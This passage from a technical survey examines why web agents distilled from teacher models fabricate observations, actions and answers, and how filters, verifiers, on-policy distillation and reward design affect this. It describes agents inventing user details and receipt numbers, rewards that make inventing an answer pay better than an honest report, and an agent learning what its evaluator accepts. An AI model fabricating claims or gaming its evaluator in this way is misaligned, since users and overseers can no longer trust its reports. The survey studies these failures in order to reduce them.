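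That explanation is less likely because hallucination also rose when they trained the model on school mathematics problems, which involved no tools.

They also tested models trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. This training is closer to trajectory fine-tuning. With no tool available, the distilled Qwen model hallucinated in 74.3% of cases and the ordinary Instruct version in 34.8%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 96.3% and 62.5%. These pairs are not well matched. DeepSeek built its distilled Llama from the plain Llama-3.1-8B, whereas the comparison model had received Meta's instruction training, which may have included practice in declining requests.

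Qwen3 avoids this problem because the same model can run with its thinking on or off. With no tool, turning thinking on raised the 8B model's rate from 4.1% to 5.4%, a difference of about four requests. With an irrelevant tool, the rate rose from 36.2% to 56.8%. The 32B model's rate rose by about four points in both tests. Here the thinking itself seems to have had an effect, since the training was the same in both cases.

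An explicit instruction not to use unlisted tools reduced the model's hallucination rate only slightly, from 90.2% to 87.5%. Further training on pairs of honest and invented answers reduced the rate to 55.8%, but also lowered the model's score on ordinary tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34.

### Imitating a reasoner and learning by reward

Many web agents learn only by imitation. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared reasoning models trained this way with others trained with rewards, or with both imitation and rewards. The models had to answer from memory factual questions in two datasets, SimpleQA and TriviaQA.

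All four models trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning were more accurate than their non-reasoning counterparts, by 0.6 to 4.7 points. All five models trained only by imitation were less accurate on average, by 0.4 to 9.6 points. Reinforcement learning alone also mostly lowered accuracy, in one case from 45.4% to 15.5% on TriviaQA.

This suggests that students trained only on a teacher's reasoning may be at particular risk. But Yao and colleagues measured correct answers, not fabrications, so a model that said it didn't know would also have lost points. Some wrong answers came from a different fault. In 17.9% of its errors on TriviaQA, one distilled model kept returning to the same flawed idea, and such loops can use up all the space for an answer. Yao and colleagues also compared models that other developers had already released, so the groups differ in data and training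 as well as method. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, describes the effect of complete training pipelines as still debated.

*More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) is the most relevant study for agents that work from screenshots. It compared eight reasoning models that take images as input with the Qwen2.5-VL models they were built on. The reasoning models hallucinated more on a set of five visual perception benchmarks, at both 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The tests used questions about images, so they don't show how the models would behave over a series of pages.

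The length of a model's reasoning seems to affect hallucination less than how the model was trained. *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that checks statements against a known simulated world, measured a hallucination rate of 4.8% for GPT-5.5 both with reasoning off and with reasoning set to high. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same change in setting raised the overall rate only from 7.2% to 8.0%, but errors in perception fell from 2.8% to 1.0% and errors about causes rose from 19.7% to 25.9%. *PhantomBench* (2026) found more hallucination in reasoning models than in others, but no increase with a larger reasoning budget.

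### New facts that damage old ones

Fine-tuning can also cause errors through the facts it teaches, whether or not those facts appear in a thought. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it couldn't, then tested it on other questions it could answer before training. Accuracy on these test questions peaked at 93% while the model was learning the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new answers. When the new facts were left out of training, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

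To find the cause, they invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some names resembled those of real cities, like "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others were random identifiers like "Loc_fcfb46ee". Training on 10,000 city-like names lowered accuracy on real places by 10.3 points, compared with 2.1 points for the same number of identifiers. With a million new places, the drop was 39 points for the city-like names and at most 4 for the identifiers.

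Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that stores each answer under a key, the model's internal representation of the subject. A training step that teaches "Bergadena is in Greece" also changes the score of "Greece" as an answer for Milan, by roughly

η · c · (k_Bergadena · k_Milan).

Here η is the learning rate, c measures how strongly the step pushes towards "Greece", and the last factor measures how similar the two keys are. The key of a random identifier has little in common with Milan's, so learning about it does little damage.

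Their remedy is a form of self-distillation. They train the model briefly on known questions, freeze a copy, and then continue training with the loss

L = L_task + λ D_KL(p_frozen ‖ p_student).

The second term penalises the model for moving away from the frozen copy's predictions. This copy has no extra information, unlike the teachers in the mathematics experiments. The drop in accuracy shrank from about 15 points to 2, and the model learned the new facts almost as well. The method also worked on 15,000 ordinary instruction examples, where accuracy on known facts ended at 85.2% instead of 79.5%.

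A teacher's web trajectories contain many new facts, such as product names, prices and the positions of menu items. If the same mechanism applies, learning them would most disturb what the student knows about similar products and menus. But the experiments tested recall without a source to consult, while a web agent usually has the page in its input. The damage also began only after the first one or two passes through the data, and the A3-Synth student made two passes in total. Even if this effect occurs in web agents, removing the thoughts might not prevent it, because actions and final answers contain facts too.

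### More inventions, or more visible ones

Fabrication is common even without a teacher, and 32.6% of the untuned Qwen model's actions were outside the allowed list. For tools, however, thoughts did more than reveal false beliefs that small models already hold. False calls are actions, and they became far more common with thoughts in the experiment that compared models with and without them. For web agents, the only comparisons of actions are those with A3-Synth and the shopping data, and they mostly favour thoughts.

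These results may be compatible, because every request in the tool tests was impossible, whereas most ordinary web tasks can be completed. Training that makes an agent more likely to act would help when the right tool or button exists and hurt when it doesn't. The tool model trained with thoughts got better at ordinary tasks and worse at reporting that a tool was missing.

The A3-Synth student shows a faint sign of the same thing. On WorkArena++, a benchmark of office tasks, training raised its overall success from 2.2% to 9.7%. But 26 of the 185 tasks were infeasible, and the agent had to recognise this. The teacher got half of these right, as did Qwen3.5-27B, a larger model without the training. The student got one right before training and none afterwards. A change of one task means nothing by itself, and an agent can fail such a task without inventing anything. But the student's score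 of zero does show that it hadn't learned this skill from its teacher. The likely reason is that the training tasks referred to things that existed on the sites and the filter kept only successful attempts, so the student may rarely have seen its teacher report that something was missing.

If this explanation is right, training on teacher thoughts could reduce fabrication on pages that contain what the agent needs and increase it on pages that don't. An average over ordinary tasks could hide both effects, so researchers comparing students trained with and without thoughts would need to count fabrications separately for each kind of page.

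## Checking and repairing teacher traces before training

Developers usually train a student only on its teacher's successful attempts. Some also check individual steps, check that the reasoning matches the action, or rewrite the task. Filtering for success alone removes few false statements and can make the teacher's guesses look like knowledge.

### Two agents and three verifiers behind Fara-7B

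Fara-7B learned from two agents that worked together. The WebSurfer read the page and chose the actions, while the Orchestrator planned the task and told the WebSurfer what to do next. After every action, the Orchestrator compared the screenshots from before and after, and recorded whether the action had worked, whether the WebSurfer was stuck in a loop, whether the task was complete, and whether the next step needed the user's consent.

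An action passed the check if it adequately explained the difference between the two screenshots. On the payment form, a click that changed nothing would fail, and the Orchestrator could tell the WebSurfer to try again before it went on as if it had paid. Awadallah and colleagues say this check helps catch hallucinations, but it tests only the effect of an action, so a false thought followed by a useful click would pass.

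Three verifiers then judged the finished attempts. The first read only text and checked whether the actions and the answer fitted the task. The second scored each attempt against a list of criteria and required more than 80% of the points. The third compared the final answer with the most informative screenshots, so it could reject, for example, a calorie count that appeared nowhere in a recipe.

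The table shows the outcomes of attempts at several kinds of task. The third column includes attempts that ran out of budget, which failed automatically.

| Task | Stopped by an error | Finished or ran out of budget | Passed the verifiers | Average actions when successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks found by exploring websites | 54% | 46% | 43% | 5 |
| Buying one item | 75% | 25% | 9% | 10 |
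| Flights | 84% | 16% | 3% | 21 |
| Hotels | 79% | 20% | 13% | 28 |
| Price comparison | 63% | 37% | 33% | 32 |
| Shopping lists of three to seven items | 64% | 35% | 21% | 51 |

Most attempts at the harder tasks stopped with an error before reaching a verifier. Some failures came from the websites rather than the teacher's reasoning. When the developers ran the browser through the hosting service Browserbase, the success rate rose from 3% to 11% for flight attempts and from 9% to 35% for buying one item. Among attempts in the table that avoided an error, about four in five flight attempts still failed verification, compared with about one in nine price-comparison attempts.

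The verifiers agreed with people in 83.3% of cases. They approved 16.7% of the failures and rejected 18.4% of the successes. Suppose these rates hold for a kind of task where one finished attempt in five succeeds. The share of failures among the approved trajectories would be

0.8 × 0.167 / (0.8 × 0.167 + 0.2 × 0.816) ≈ 0.45.

It would be about 2% where nine in ten attempts succeed. The published rates are averages, so the rates for each kind of task may differ, but hard tasks probably produce the least reliable training data.

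### How a success filter turns guesses into knowledge

A perfect verifier would remove all of these failures but would still keep correct guesses. Suppose a user asks whether an item is in stock, the answer appears only on the item's page, and half of all items are in stock. In 1,000 attempts, the teacher opens that page 200 times and answers correctly. In the other 800, it guesses and is right 400 times.

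The filter keeps 600 trajectories, and 400 of them contain a guess. It has lowered the share of guesses from 80% to 67%, but every guess that remains is correct:

P(right | guess) = 0.5

P(right | guess, kept) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1.

A verifier that expects a yes or a no discards the teacher's wrong guesses and keeps the correct ones, so in the remaining data guessing works as well as looking and takes fewer steps. A student that copies the guesses will be wrong half the time. The verifier would also have discarded any attempt in which the teacher answered that it couldn't tell.

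The effect on the student is the same as in the earlier stock example, but here the teacher's statements are all true because the developer discarded the false ones, rather than because the teacher knew the answer. The student can't tell the difference from the training data.

With a more accurate verifier, more of the approved guesses are correct. About 83% would be correct at the error rates of Fara-7B's verifiers, and 100% with a perfect verifier. Repeated attempts make the problem worse. If the teacher tries each task eight times, at least one guess succeeds on 1 − 0.5⁸, or 99.6%, of tasks, so almost every unanswerable question would enter the data with a correct answer.

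A verifier can reject lucky answers by checking for evidence as well as correctness. Fara-7B's screenshot verifier, for example, should reject a correct answer of "in stock" if no screenshot supports it. But this check covers only the final answer. The teacher might guess halfway through that a discount code is still valid. If completing the task depends on that guess, the filter keeps only the attempts where it was right. Otherwise, false guesses are as common in the training data as in the teacher's original attempts.

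### A teacher that read more than its student

The WebSurfer received each page as an accessibility tree and a screenshot with numbered boxes around the elements, along with the Orchestrator's instructions. Its student gets plain screenshots and the page's URL. To build the training data, Awadallah and colleagues replaced each element's number with the coordinates of its centre and used the WebSurfer's reasoning text as the student's thoughts.

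This translation gives the student an action it can perform, but the thought may still rest on something the student can't see. For example, a tree can list an option called "Pay by bank transfer" inside a closed menu. The teacher could truthfully write that the form accepts bank transfers and then open the menu. The student's screenshot shows only a menu with an arrow, so the student would learn to name an option before seeing it. By the argument about hidden information, this should encourage fabricated observations. This is an inference from the design, since nobody has compared Fara-7B with a version trained on thoughts written from screenshots alone.

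The gap may well be small. Most clicks land on visible elements, and what the tree reveals about them is often readable on the screen too. The screenshot verifier should also reject a final answer that only the tree supports.

These agents can also store a fact for later with a memorise action. In one training trajectory, the teacher stores the price of GitHub Copilot Pro, $10 a month or $100 a year. Awadallah and colleagues included the action partly to reduce hallucinations about pages that are no longer visible. It helps only if the student can see the fact when storing it. If the teacher takes a price from the tree, which the student can't see, the student learns to store a made-up number.

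The Orchestrator's instructions create another difference. When the WebSurfer had to stop, for example before a purchase, the program disabled every other action but let it write its own explanation. The WebSurfer was giving reasons for a decision it hadn't made, as ActRe did for randomly sampled actions. The risk is lower here because the reason for stopping, such as a login form, is usually on the screen. Fara-7B stopped in time in 19 of 23 test tasks.

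Some of the other training data avoids the gap because the student's input includes everything the answer depends on. The developers had GPT-5 write questions answerable from a single screenshot, then trained the student on the questions and answers.

### What Fara-1.5 added

For Fara-1.5, a single agent running on GPT-5.4 replaced the earlier pair of teacher agents, so no Orchestrator gave hints. The new teacher used nearly the same actions as the student. The developers also turned off abilities that a small model would struggle to copy, such as writing a complex URL to bypass a site's search form. The new teacher's success rate on Online-Mind2Web was 16 points higher than the old pair's.

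A trajectory from a live website had to pass three checks:

- **Correctness.** The Universal Verifier's process score had to be at least 0.8.
- **Efficiency.** A language model looked for loops and unnecessary actions, and its rating had to be at least 4 out of 5.
- **Consulting the user.** The agent had to ask for missing information and get permission for anything irreversible.

The correctness check can pass some false answers because it uses the process score rather than the yes-or-no outcome. In one test, Fara-1.5 had to list five research jobs in Madison, Wisconsin, and one of the jobs it listed was in Verona, another town. The judge marked the outcome a failure but gave a process score of 0.94. A teacher's trajectory with that score would be above the threshold.

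The third check is for invented user information, which the other two can miss. A language model first decides whether the user gave permission, specified the task fully, and supplied the necessary personal details. Each of the eight possible combinations of these answers has an expected behaviour. For instance, if the user has left out an email address, the agent should ask for it, and a trajectory in which it types a made-up address should fail the check.

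Awadallah and colleagues collected 8,505 training trajectories of an agent filling in forms, using 133 real forms. In 71% of the trajectories, the agent asks the user at least one question. In one example, the agent fills in a colleague's performance review. The form requires a comment on what she could do better, which the user hasn't supplied, so the agent asks for the exact wording, enters the reply and submits the form. The researchers also corrected their benchmark, WebTailBench, which had penalized agents for stopping at a page that asked for customer details, even when continuing would have meant inventing them.

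The developers had access to the databases behind six simulated sites, including an email service and a calendar. For tasks that changed something, a program compared the database before and after, as in *Agent-Diff*, and a language model judged whether the difference was what the user wanted. For questions, the same model compared the answer with a stored one. This makes the verdict on the outcome more reliable but does not check the thoughts in the trace.

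The developers also deliberately generated some impossible tasks. These give the teacher a reason to report that something is missing, which the A3-Synth student may have lacked. Other examples pair an instruction with an unrelated screenshot, and the right response is to decline. Safety and instruction-following examples, which include these, together make up only 0.1% of the mix.

After this filtering, the students still hallucinated more than their teacher. The table lists the percentage of trajectories with each kind of error, according to a judge built on the Universal Verifier. These percentages seem to cover only trajectories in which the judge found some error, because the table lists execution errors in 74.6% of GPT-5.4's WebVoyager trajectories, although the model completes 93.4% of those tasks.

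| Error and benchmark | 4B student | 9B student | 27B student | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any hallucination, WebVoyager | 46.8 | 42.5 | 37.8 | 22.0 |
| Any hallucination, Online-Mind2Web | 53.6 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 24.7 |
| Any hallucination, WebTailBench | 64.7 | 64.6 | 56.5 | 28.6 |
| Aiming at an element not on the screen, WebVoyager | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 2.5 |
| Aiming at an element not on the screen, Online-Mind2Web | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 4.2 |
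| Aiming at an element not on the screen, WebTailBench | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 7.1 |

Hallucinations were about twice as common in the students' flawed trajectories as in the teacher's. Most contradicted the evidence, and a smaller number had no basis. The difference doesn't show that the training data caused the hallucinations, because small models may misread more pages and there are no figures for the Qwen3.5 models before training.

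The last three rows show the opposite pattern. The students almost never aimed at an element that wasn't on the screen, while the teacher did so fairly often. The filters may have removed the teacher's attempts that contained this mistake, or the students may have been less inclined to expect a button they couldn't see. No published comparison checks the judge's error labels against human labels, so small differences mean little.

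Invented user information also persisted. It belongs to a category of fabricated actions that appeared in 6.6% of the smallest student's flawed WebTailBench trajectories, 3.9% of the middle student's and 2.3% of the largest student's, compared with 0.2% of the teacher's flawed trajectories.

### Skipping a bad step and learning from the recovery

The Fara pipelines keep or discard whole trajectories. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OPENCUA*, judged each step separately. They trained agents to operate desktop computers, browsers included, on 22,625 tasks that people had recorded on their own machines. The recordings contained mistakes, and the researchers chose to keep them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the thoughts afterwards, in three roles:

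1. The reflector compares the screenshots before and after an action, and checks both the action and the thought written for it. If the step is wrong or redundant, it explains why, and training skips the step. If the step is right, it describes what changed.
2. The generator writes the thought for a step from the goal, the history, the reflector's earlier notes, the screenshots and the recorded action. A red marker and an enlarged image show where the person clicked.
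3. The summariser rewrites vague goals and scores the whole trajectory.

If someone presses "Cancel" on a payment form by mistake and then reopens it, the student doesn't train on the mistaken click but does train on the next step. The thought in that step can begin "The last click closed the form", because the screenshots in the step's input support that sentence.

The annotator therefore doesn't have to justify bad actions, but hindsight annotation has other risks. The generator receives the action, and if it mentions the red marker, it describes something absent from the student's screenshot. The reflector receives the next screenshot, so it might accept a thought that reveals what the click will do.

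Wang and colleagues also found that screenshots taken just before a click can give away the target, because the mouse pointer is already on the button. A student model could then learn to click wherever the pointer is. To prevent this, they went back to the moment before the pointer began to move and used the last frame that looked different.

In their ablation, a Qwen2-VL-7B student completed 11.5% of tasks on the desktop benchmark OSWorld when trained on shorter thoughts and 15.3% when trained on the new ones. The new thoughts were longer and contained more planning as well as the reflector's corrections, so the gain can't be attributed to skipping bad steps. The researchers suspect the student became better at correcting itself. They didn't count false statements.

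They also leave earlier thoughts out of the agent's input and keep a one-line description of each earlier action, which limits how long a fabricated claim can persist. When they included the thoughts, performance didn't improve, and they suggest that the longer history may introduce hallucinations. In an agent like this, a false "Payment received" in one thought would be gone at the next step unless the one-line description repeated it, whereas Fara-1.5 would keep it until the end of the task.

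### Matching the thought to the click

In *GUI-Libra*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a thought for each step of existing recordings, mostly from phones. To deal with unjustified actions, they showed the model the recorded action but let it choose another if it had a good reason. The recorded click coordinates stayed the same, however. If the recording shows a click on "Cancel" and the model chooses "Confirm Payment", the student would get a thought about confirming the payment with a click on "Cancel".

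Yang and colleagues used two filters to look for such steps. First, they ran the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B ten times on each step and dropped the step if fewer than three runs matched the recorded action. Second, a larger model drew a box around the element that the annotator had named, and they kept the step only if the recorded click fell inside the box. Together, the filters cut 170,000 steps to 81,000, about 14% of which came from the web.

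The first filter has the useful side effect of often removing steps whose recorded action depends on hidden information, because the model that repeats the step isn't shown that action. UI-TARS's thought bootstrapping also hid the action, but it accepted a single match. Requiring three matches in ten is stricter, though not by much when there are few options. A model that picked at random would pass 47% of the time on the payment form, and 95% of the time with only two options. The filter also discards correct steps that are merely hard for a small model.

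The second filter would catch the mismatch between "Cancel" and "Confirm Payment", but it is less suited to catching an invented button. If the model is asked to box a "Submit" button on a form that has none, it may well choose "Confirm Payment" as the closest match, and a click there would pass. Neither filter checks the rest of the thought, which averages 210 tokens.

Thoughts of that length also made the model fine-tuned by Yang and colleagues much worse at locating elements on the screen, while the same training without the thoughts made it only slightly worse. In the loss mask, they therefore kept a weight of 1 for the tokens of the thought and gave higher weights to those of the action and its coordinates. For example, if a 210-token thought is followed by a 50-token action, the thought makes up 81% of the total weight when all tokens count equally, and 51% when the action's tokens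 count four times as much. They also trained the student on copies of the steps without thoughts.

The eight-billion-parameter version scored 8.7 points higher on Online-Mind2Web than the model it started from. This gain is in task success, and it reflects the whole method, which also included reinforcement learning. Giving the thoughts less weight in training might reduce what the model learns from false ones, but it would reduce what it learns from careful ones just as much.

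### Rewriting a task that can't be done

Some false statements in teacher traces originate in the task. A language model that proposes tasks after briefly viewing a website may write one that requires a filter or an account setting the site doesn't have. The teacher then has to fail, object or invent something. *Adapting Web Agents with Synthetic Supervision* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents SynthAgent, a system that repairs the task while the teacher works on it.

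The system rewrites the task when the page lacks something the task mentions, when the task lacks a necessary detail such as a username, or when the agent stalls. An agent has stalled if it takes three actions in a row without effect or goes through the same loop twice. GPT-4.1 then adds the missing detail, adjusts the task to fit the page, or simplifies it, while staying close to the original goal. For example, a task to press "Submit" on the payment form might become one to press "Confirm Payment".

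The early steps may no longer fit the new task, so GPT-4.1 edits the trajectory once it is complete. It can delete a step, swap two steps that don't affect each other, discard the whole trajectory or leave it alone. It edits the recorded steps without running the browser again, so an edit can remove information that a later step relies on. For example, if it deleted the step where the agent looked up a card fee, a later answer that quotes the fee would have no support in the student's input.

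Wang and colleagues compared SynthAgent with Explorer, an earlier method that revises the task at every step. Explorer changed its tasks 8.6 times on average, and 68.3% of its trajectories ran past the limit of 30 actions. The figures for SynthAgent were 2.0 and 6.3%. Training on Explorer's data made the student worse than before. The comparison is good evidence for changing tasks only when something conflicts, but it doesn't show how many fabrications the repairs prevented. SynthAgent's training formula covers only actions, so the method also does little to prevent false thoughts.

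Repairing every impossible task also removes the examples in which a teacher reports that something is missing, which Fara-1.5's developers deliberately created. A developer could instead repair some of the tasks that are impossible by accident and keep others, with an honest refusal as the correct ending.

### Checking each sentence against the page

None of these pipelines tests every statement in a thought against exactly what the student will see. Such a check would take the input that the student gets at that step, without the accessibility tree, the recorded action or the next page, and ask of each sentence whether the input supports it. It would give different results from an outcome check:

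| Thought | Outcome | Outcome check | Sentence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The item is in stock, so I will order it," on a page that doesn't show the stock | The order goes through | Keep | Reject the claim about stock |
| "I will press Submit," before a click on "Confirm Payment" | The payment goes through | Keep | Reject the button's name |
| "The page doesn't show the stock, so I will open the item's page" | The site crashes | Discard | Keep |

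A student needs to learn from the last thought, but an outcome check discards it. The sentence check would need to exempt plans and predictions, because no page can support them in advance.

Cost is probably not the main obstacle to checking each step. The screenshot verifier for Fara-7B, running on GPT-5, cost about two cents per trajectory. If checking a single step cost as much, checking the million steps in the Fara-7B dataset would cost about $20,000. Producing and verifying the trajectories cost several times that in total, at roughly a dollar each.

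Accuracy is a harder problem, since the best judge tested by Wan and colleagues found fewer than half of the wrong steps. Checkers can also flag true sentences. A seven-step trajectory with three sentences per thought has 21 sentences. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of true sentences, a trajectory with no false statements has only a 34% chance (0.95²¹) of passing unflagged, so discarding every flagged trajectory would waste most of the good data.

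Removing only the flagged sentence would make more sense. Setting its loss mask to 0 stops the student from learning to write it, but the sentence stays in the input, where the student may learn to rely on it. Deleting the sentence avoids this but may leave the next action without a reason. A model could write a replacement from the student's own input, but that replacement would also need checking. Even flawless thoughts would cover only the pages the teacher visited, and a student that makes a mistake soon reaches pages the teacher never visited.

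## Training on the agent's own steps, and checks while it runs

A teacher model that pays an invoice on the first attempt gives no example of how to handle a failed payment. If the student model's click misses and the form stays on the screen, the student faces a combination of page and history that is not in its training data, and it may write "Payment received" anyway. Developers can train the student on steps it takes itself, or have the program that runs the agent check its actions and claims before accepting them.

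### How one mistake leads to more

Suppose a student makes a mistake on 2% of steps and never recovers after the first one. In a task of T steps, the number of steps it spends off course is on average

Σₜ (1 − 0.98ᵗ), for t from 1 to T.

This comes to about 1 bad step in a ten-step task and 7.7 in a thirty-step task, so tripling the length multiplies the number of bad steps by more than seven. A student that recovered immediately from each mistake would average only 0.6 bad steps in thirty. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that, in the worst case, an imitator's error grows with the square of the task's length. If the imitator also trains on the states it reaches itself, the error grows only in proportion to the length.

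They looked for this gap in agents that repair software. They let the student act and measured how far its word choices diverged from the teacher's in the situations it reached. During imitation training, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126. The rise fits the idea that the teacher's trajectories don't cover the student's situations. The measure includes all of the student's text, so it doesn't show whether false statements became more common.

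### Better predictions, worse agents

The evidence for web agents comes from *Fine-Tuning Web Agents*, a 2024 workshop paper by Caccia, Thakkar and colleagues. Their student was Llama-3.1-8B, and their teachers were Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral Large 2. The training set held 32,000 successful episodes from WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow. They tested the students on WorkArena and on MiniWoB, a collection of small artificial web pages.

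They varied the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, and tracked how well each student predicted the teachers' trajectories. On new versions of familiar WorkArena tasks, the student that predicted the trajectories worst was the best agent. On tasks missing from the training data, all the students ended up predicting about equally well, but one of them lost its ability to do the tasks on both benchmarks. Each result is an average of only two training runs, so the exact ranking may change with more runs. Even so, developers who choose a student by its loss on the teacher's data may not get the best agent.

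The study also supports training on written reasoning. The student trained only on trajectories that included it beat the original model by nearly 15% and the student trained on the next best dataset by almost 5%.

One student did best after 5,120 training samples, then got worse. After 10,240 and 15,360 samples, it began every attempt at switching the current user with click('a324'), a command the instructions gave as an example of the required format. On any page without an element a324, that action is fabricated. The student had also nearly stopped writing thoughts by then.

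Caccia and colleagues suggest two causes for the decline: the difference between the situations the teacher and student face, and the loss of reasoning skills from the model's original training. The a324 clicks fit the second cause better. They came at the first step, so earlier mistakes by the student can't explain them. Training on the student's own steps might not be enough to prevent this kind of failure, though it would expose it.

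### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task, an evaluator scores the attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. In *WebGym*, Bai, Taymanov and colleagues (2026) trained the general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct this way, with about 292,000 tasks on nearly 128,000 websites. The agent worked from screenshots, and they didn't first train it on a teacher's web trajectories.

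GPT-4o evaluated each attempt in three stages:

1. It went through the screenshots and kept those relevant to the task.
2. It checked every fact that the task required, such as a price or a date, against those screenshots.
3. It listed the claims in the agent's final answer and failed the attempt if any of them appeared in no screenshot.

The instructions for the third stage warn the evaluator to expect made-up answers. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it passed everything and 0 otherwise.

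In one example, the agent had to name the food groups that the Whole30 diet excludes and give the programme's reason for each. It listed the groups correctly and added general reasons, such as identifying food sensitivities. An evaluator that had only the task description approved the answer. When it had the list of required facts, it rejected the answer because the screenshots didn't give a reason for each group. A human judge also considered the attempt a failure.

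Training raised success from 26.2% to 42.9% on 1,167 tasks, all on websites the agent had not visited in training. The 42.9% is a little optimistic because it is the highest point of the test curve. The same type of evaluator apparently scored training and testing, so the agent may also have learned what this evaluator accepts. Bai and colleagues compared the evaluator with human labels on 80 trajectories and found that the list of facts made its approvals more reliable.

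The paper tests several parts of its method separately, but not the rule against unsupported claims, and it doesn't report a fabrication rate before or after training. The gain therefore shows that an agent can learn under this rule, but not how much the rule reduced fabrication.

The reward has a weakness that a better judge wouldn't remove. If the agent can't find a receipt number and says so, the required fact is missing and the reward is 0. If it invents a number, the reward is also 0, unless the evaluator makes a mistake. With m for the chance that an invented answer passes, the expected rewards are

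honest report: 0; invented answer: m.

Even a small m favours inventing an answer. Training also uses only successful attempts, so it never directly lowers the probability of an invented answer that failed. Impossible tasks that reward an honest report, like those in Fara-1.5's training data, would counter the incentive to invent answers.

### False thoughts in successful attempts

The evaluator checks claims in the final answer, but training applies to the whole attempt. With R for the reward, WebGym maximises the average of

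1[R = 1] · Σₜ log p(aₜ | q, o₀, …, oₜ),

where aₜ is everything the agent outputs at step t. In WebGym this includes notes on what it has found and which parts of the task it has finished. Suppose the agent writes "I will press Submit", clicks "Confirm Payment" and correctly reports the receipt number. The attempt earns the full reward, and training makes the sentence about the missing button more likely along with the rest.

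This doesn't mean that false thoughts must spread. Let f be the share of attempts that contain a certain false thought, s_F the success rate of those attempts and s_T the success rate of the others. Among the successful attempts, the share is

f′ = f·s_F / (f·s_F + (1 − f)·s_T).

If f is 20% and the false thought halves the success rate from 40% to 20%, its share falls to 11% and keeps falling in later rounds. If it has no effect on success, its share stays at 20%. A reward for the final answer therefore removes false thoughts only to the extent that they cause failures. Thoughts that go with more success become more common even if they are false. A strict step limit might also make false thoughts more common, because guessing takes fewer steps than looking. Bai and colleagues gained almost five points by shortening the limit, but didn't check how the agent's thoughts changed.

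The agent's notes are also a risk because its instructions let it add facts but forbid it to change earlier ones, so a false "Payment received" would stay there. The notes do help the agent complete tasks. In one comparison, the best success rate was 34.5% with them and 31.5% without.

Developers can also withhold reward from individual steps. Bai and colleagues excluded any step that left the screenshot unchanged, even in a successful attempt, because agents often repeated useless clicks. This raised the best success rate from 33.0% to 34.5%. A similar filter could exclude steps whose thoughts mention something absent from the page, but it would need a judge that can read those thoughts accurately.

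### Corrections from a teacher

A teacher can also correct the student at each step. Luo and colleagues give the example of a student that calls a tool without a required argument and gets an error message. The teacher can read the message and supply the corrected call. The teacher's own successful trajectories would rarely contain this kind of correction.

In the standard form of on-policy distillation, the student writes its own thoughts and actions, and the teacher reads the same text and gives the probability it would have assigned to each token. The training signal for token yₜ is

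log p_teacher(yₜ | history) − log p_student(yₜ | history).

Suppose the form is unchanged after a click and the student starts to write "Payment received". If the student gives "received" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the signal is ln(0.01/0.6), or about −4.1, and training makes the word less likely. The correction applies to the false thought itself, whether or not the task succeeds.

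Li and colleagues compared this method with imitation on 466 software repair tasks. They also tested DAgger-style training, a mixed method in which the teacher takes some of the turns, and fewer as training goes on. At every turn, including the student's, the teacher writes what it would do, and the student learns to imitate that. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
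|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Imitation of the teacher's trajectories | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4 | 26.2 |
| Mixed turns with the teacher's corrections | 27.3 | 29.8 |

On-policy distillation was no better than imitation for the smaller model, given a standard error of about two points for each score. The advantage of mixed turns is more convincing, especially for the larger model.

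One weakness of on-policy distillation is that the teacher has to continue from whatever the student has written. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) points out that a teacher able to solve a problem from the start may still give poor guidance when it has to continue from faulty reasoning. For example, if the student has already written "Payment received" and the page that refutes it is no longer in the history, the teacher may well build on the false claim.

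Several methods try to limit this. *SOD* (2026) adjusts the weight of the teacher's signal at each step according to how far the student and teacher diverge. In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents* (2026), the teacher takes over whole turns early in training and later withdraws. *Look Ahead Before You Distill* (2026) tests a correction by running the student for three more turns with and without it. This test would keep a false but useful correction, because the result is based on what follows the correction.

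Other methods give the teacher extra information. *LiteGUI* (2026) shows the teacher a correct, human-verified action, because small students that operate graphical interfaces often produce wrong coordinates or broken commands. *Learn How to Act from Your Own Interactions* (2026) also uses a better-informed teacher and reports higher success on two benchmarks for interface agents. Such a teacher may favour thoughts that the student can't support from the page it sees, so the problem with hidden information may return even though the student is training on its own steps.

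### Rewriting a web agent's failures

Token probabilities are often unavailable for closed commercial models, so a developer who wants such a teacher has to work with its text. Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *Teaching Agents in their Own Style*, developed a method for web agents called WebKD, with GPT-5.5 as the teacher:

1. The student first imitates GPT-5.5's successful trajectories.
2. It then attempts training tasks itself, and the developers collect its failures.
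3. GPT-5.5 reads each failed attempt and picks the first step that set it on the path to failure.
4. From that step on, GPT-5.5 rewrites the student's thoughts, plan, notes and action. At each step it receives the page and history that the student had, along with samples of the student's writing to imitate.
5. A filter discards rewritten steps with unsupported claims, and the student trains on the rest.

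The rewritten actions never run in the browser, so each later page still results from the student's mistake. On the payment form, the teacher might change a failed click on "Submit" into a click on "Confirm Payment". At the next step the form is still open, and the teacher could write, "The form hasn't changed, so the payment hasn't gone through," a sentence that would never appear in training data made only of clean successes.

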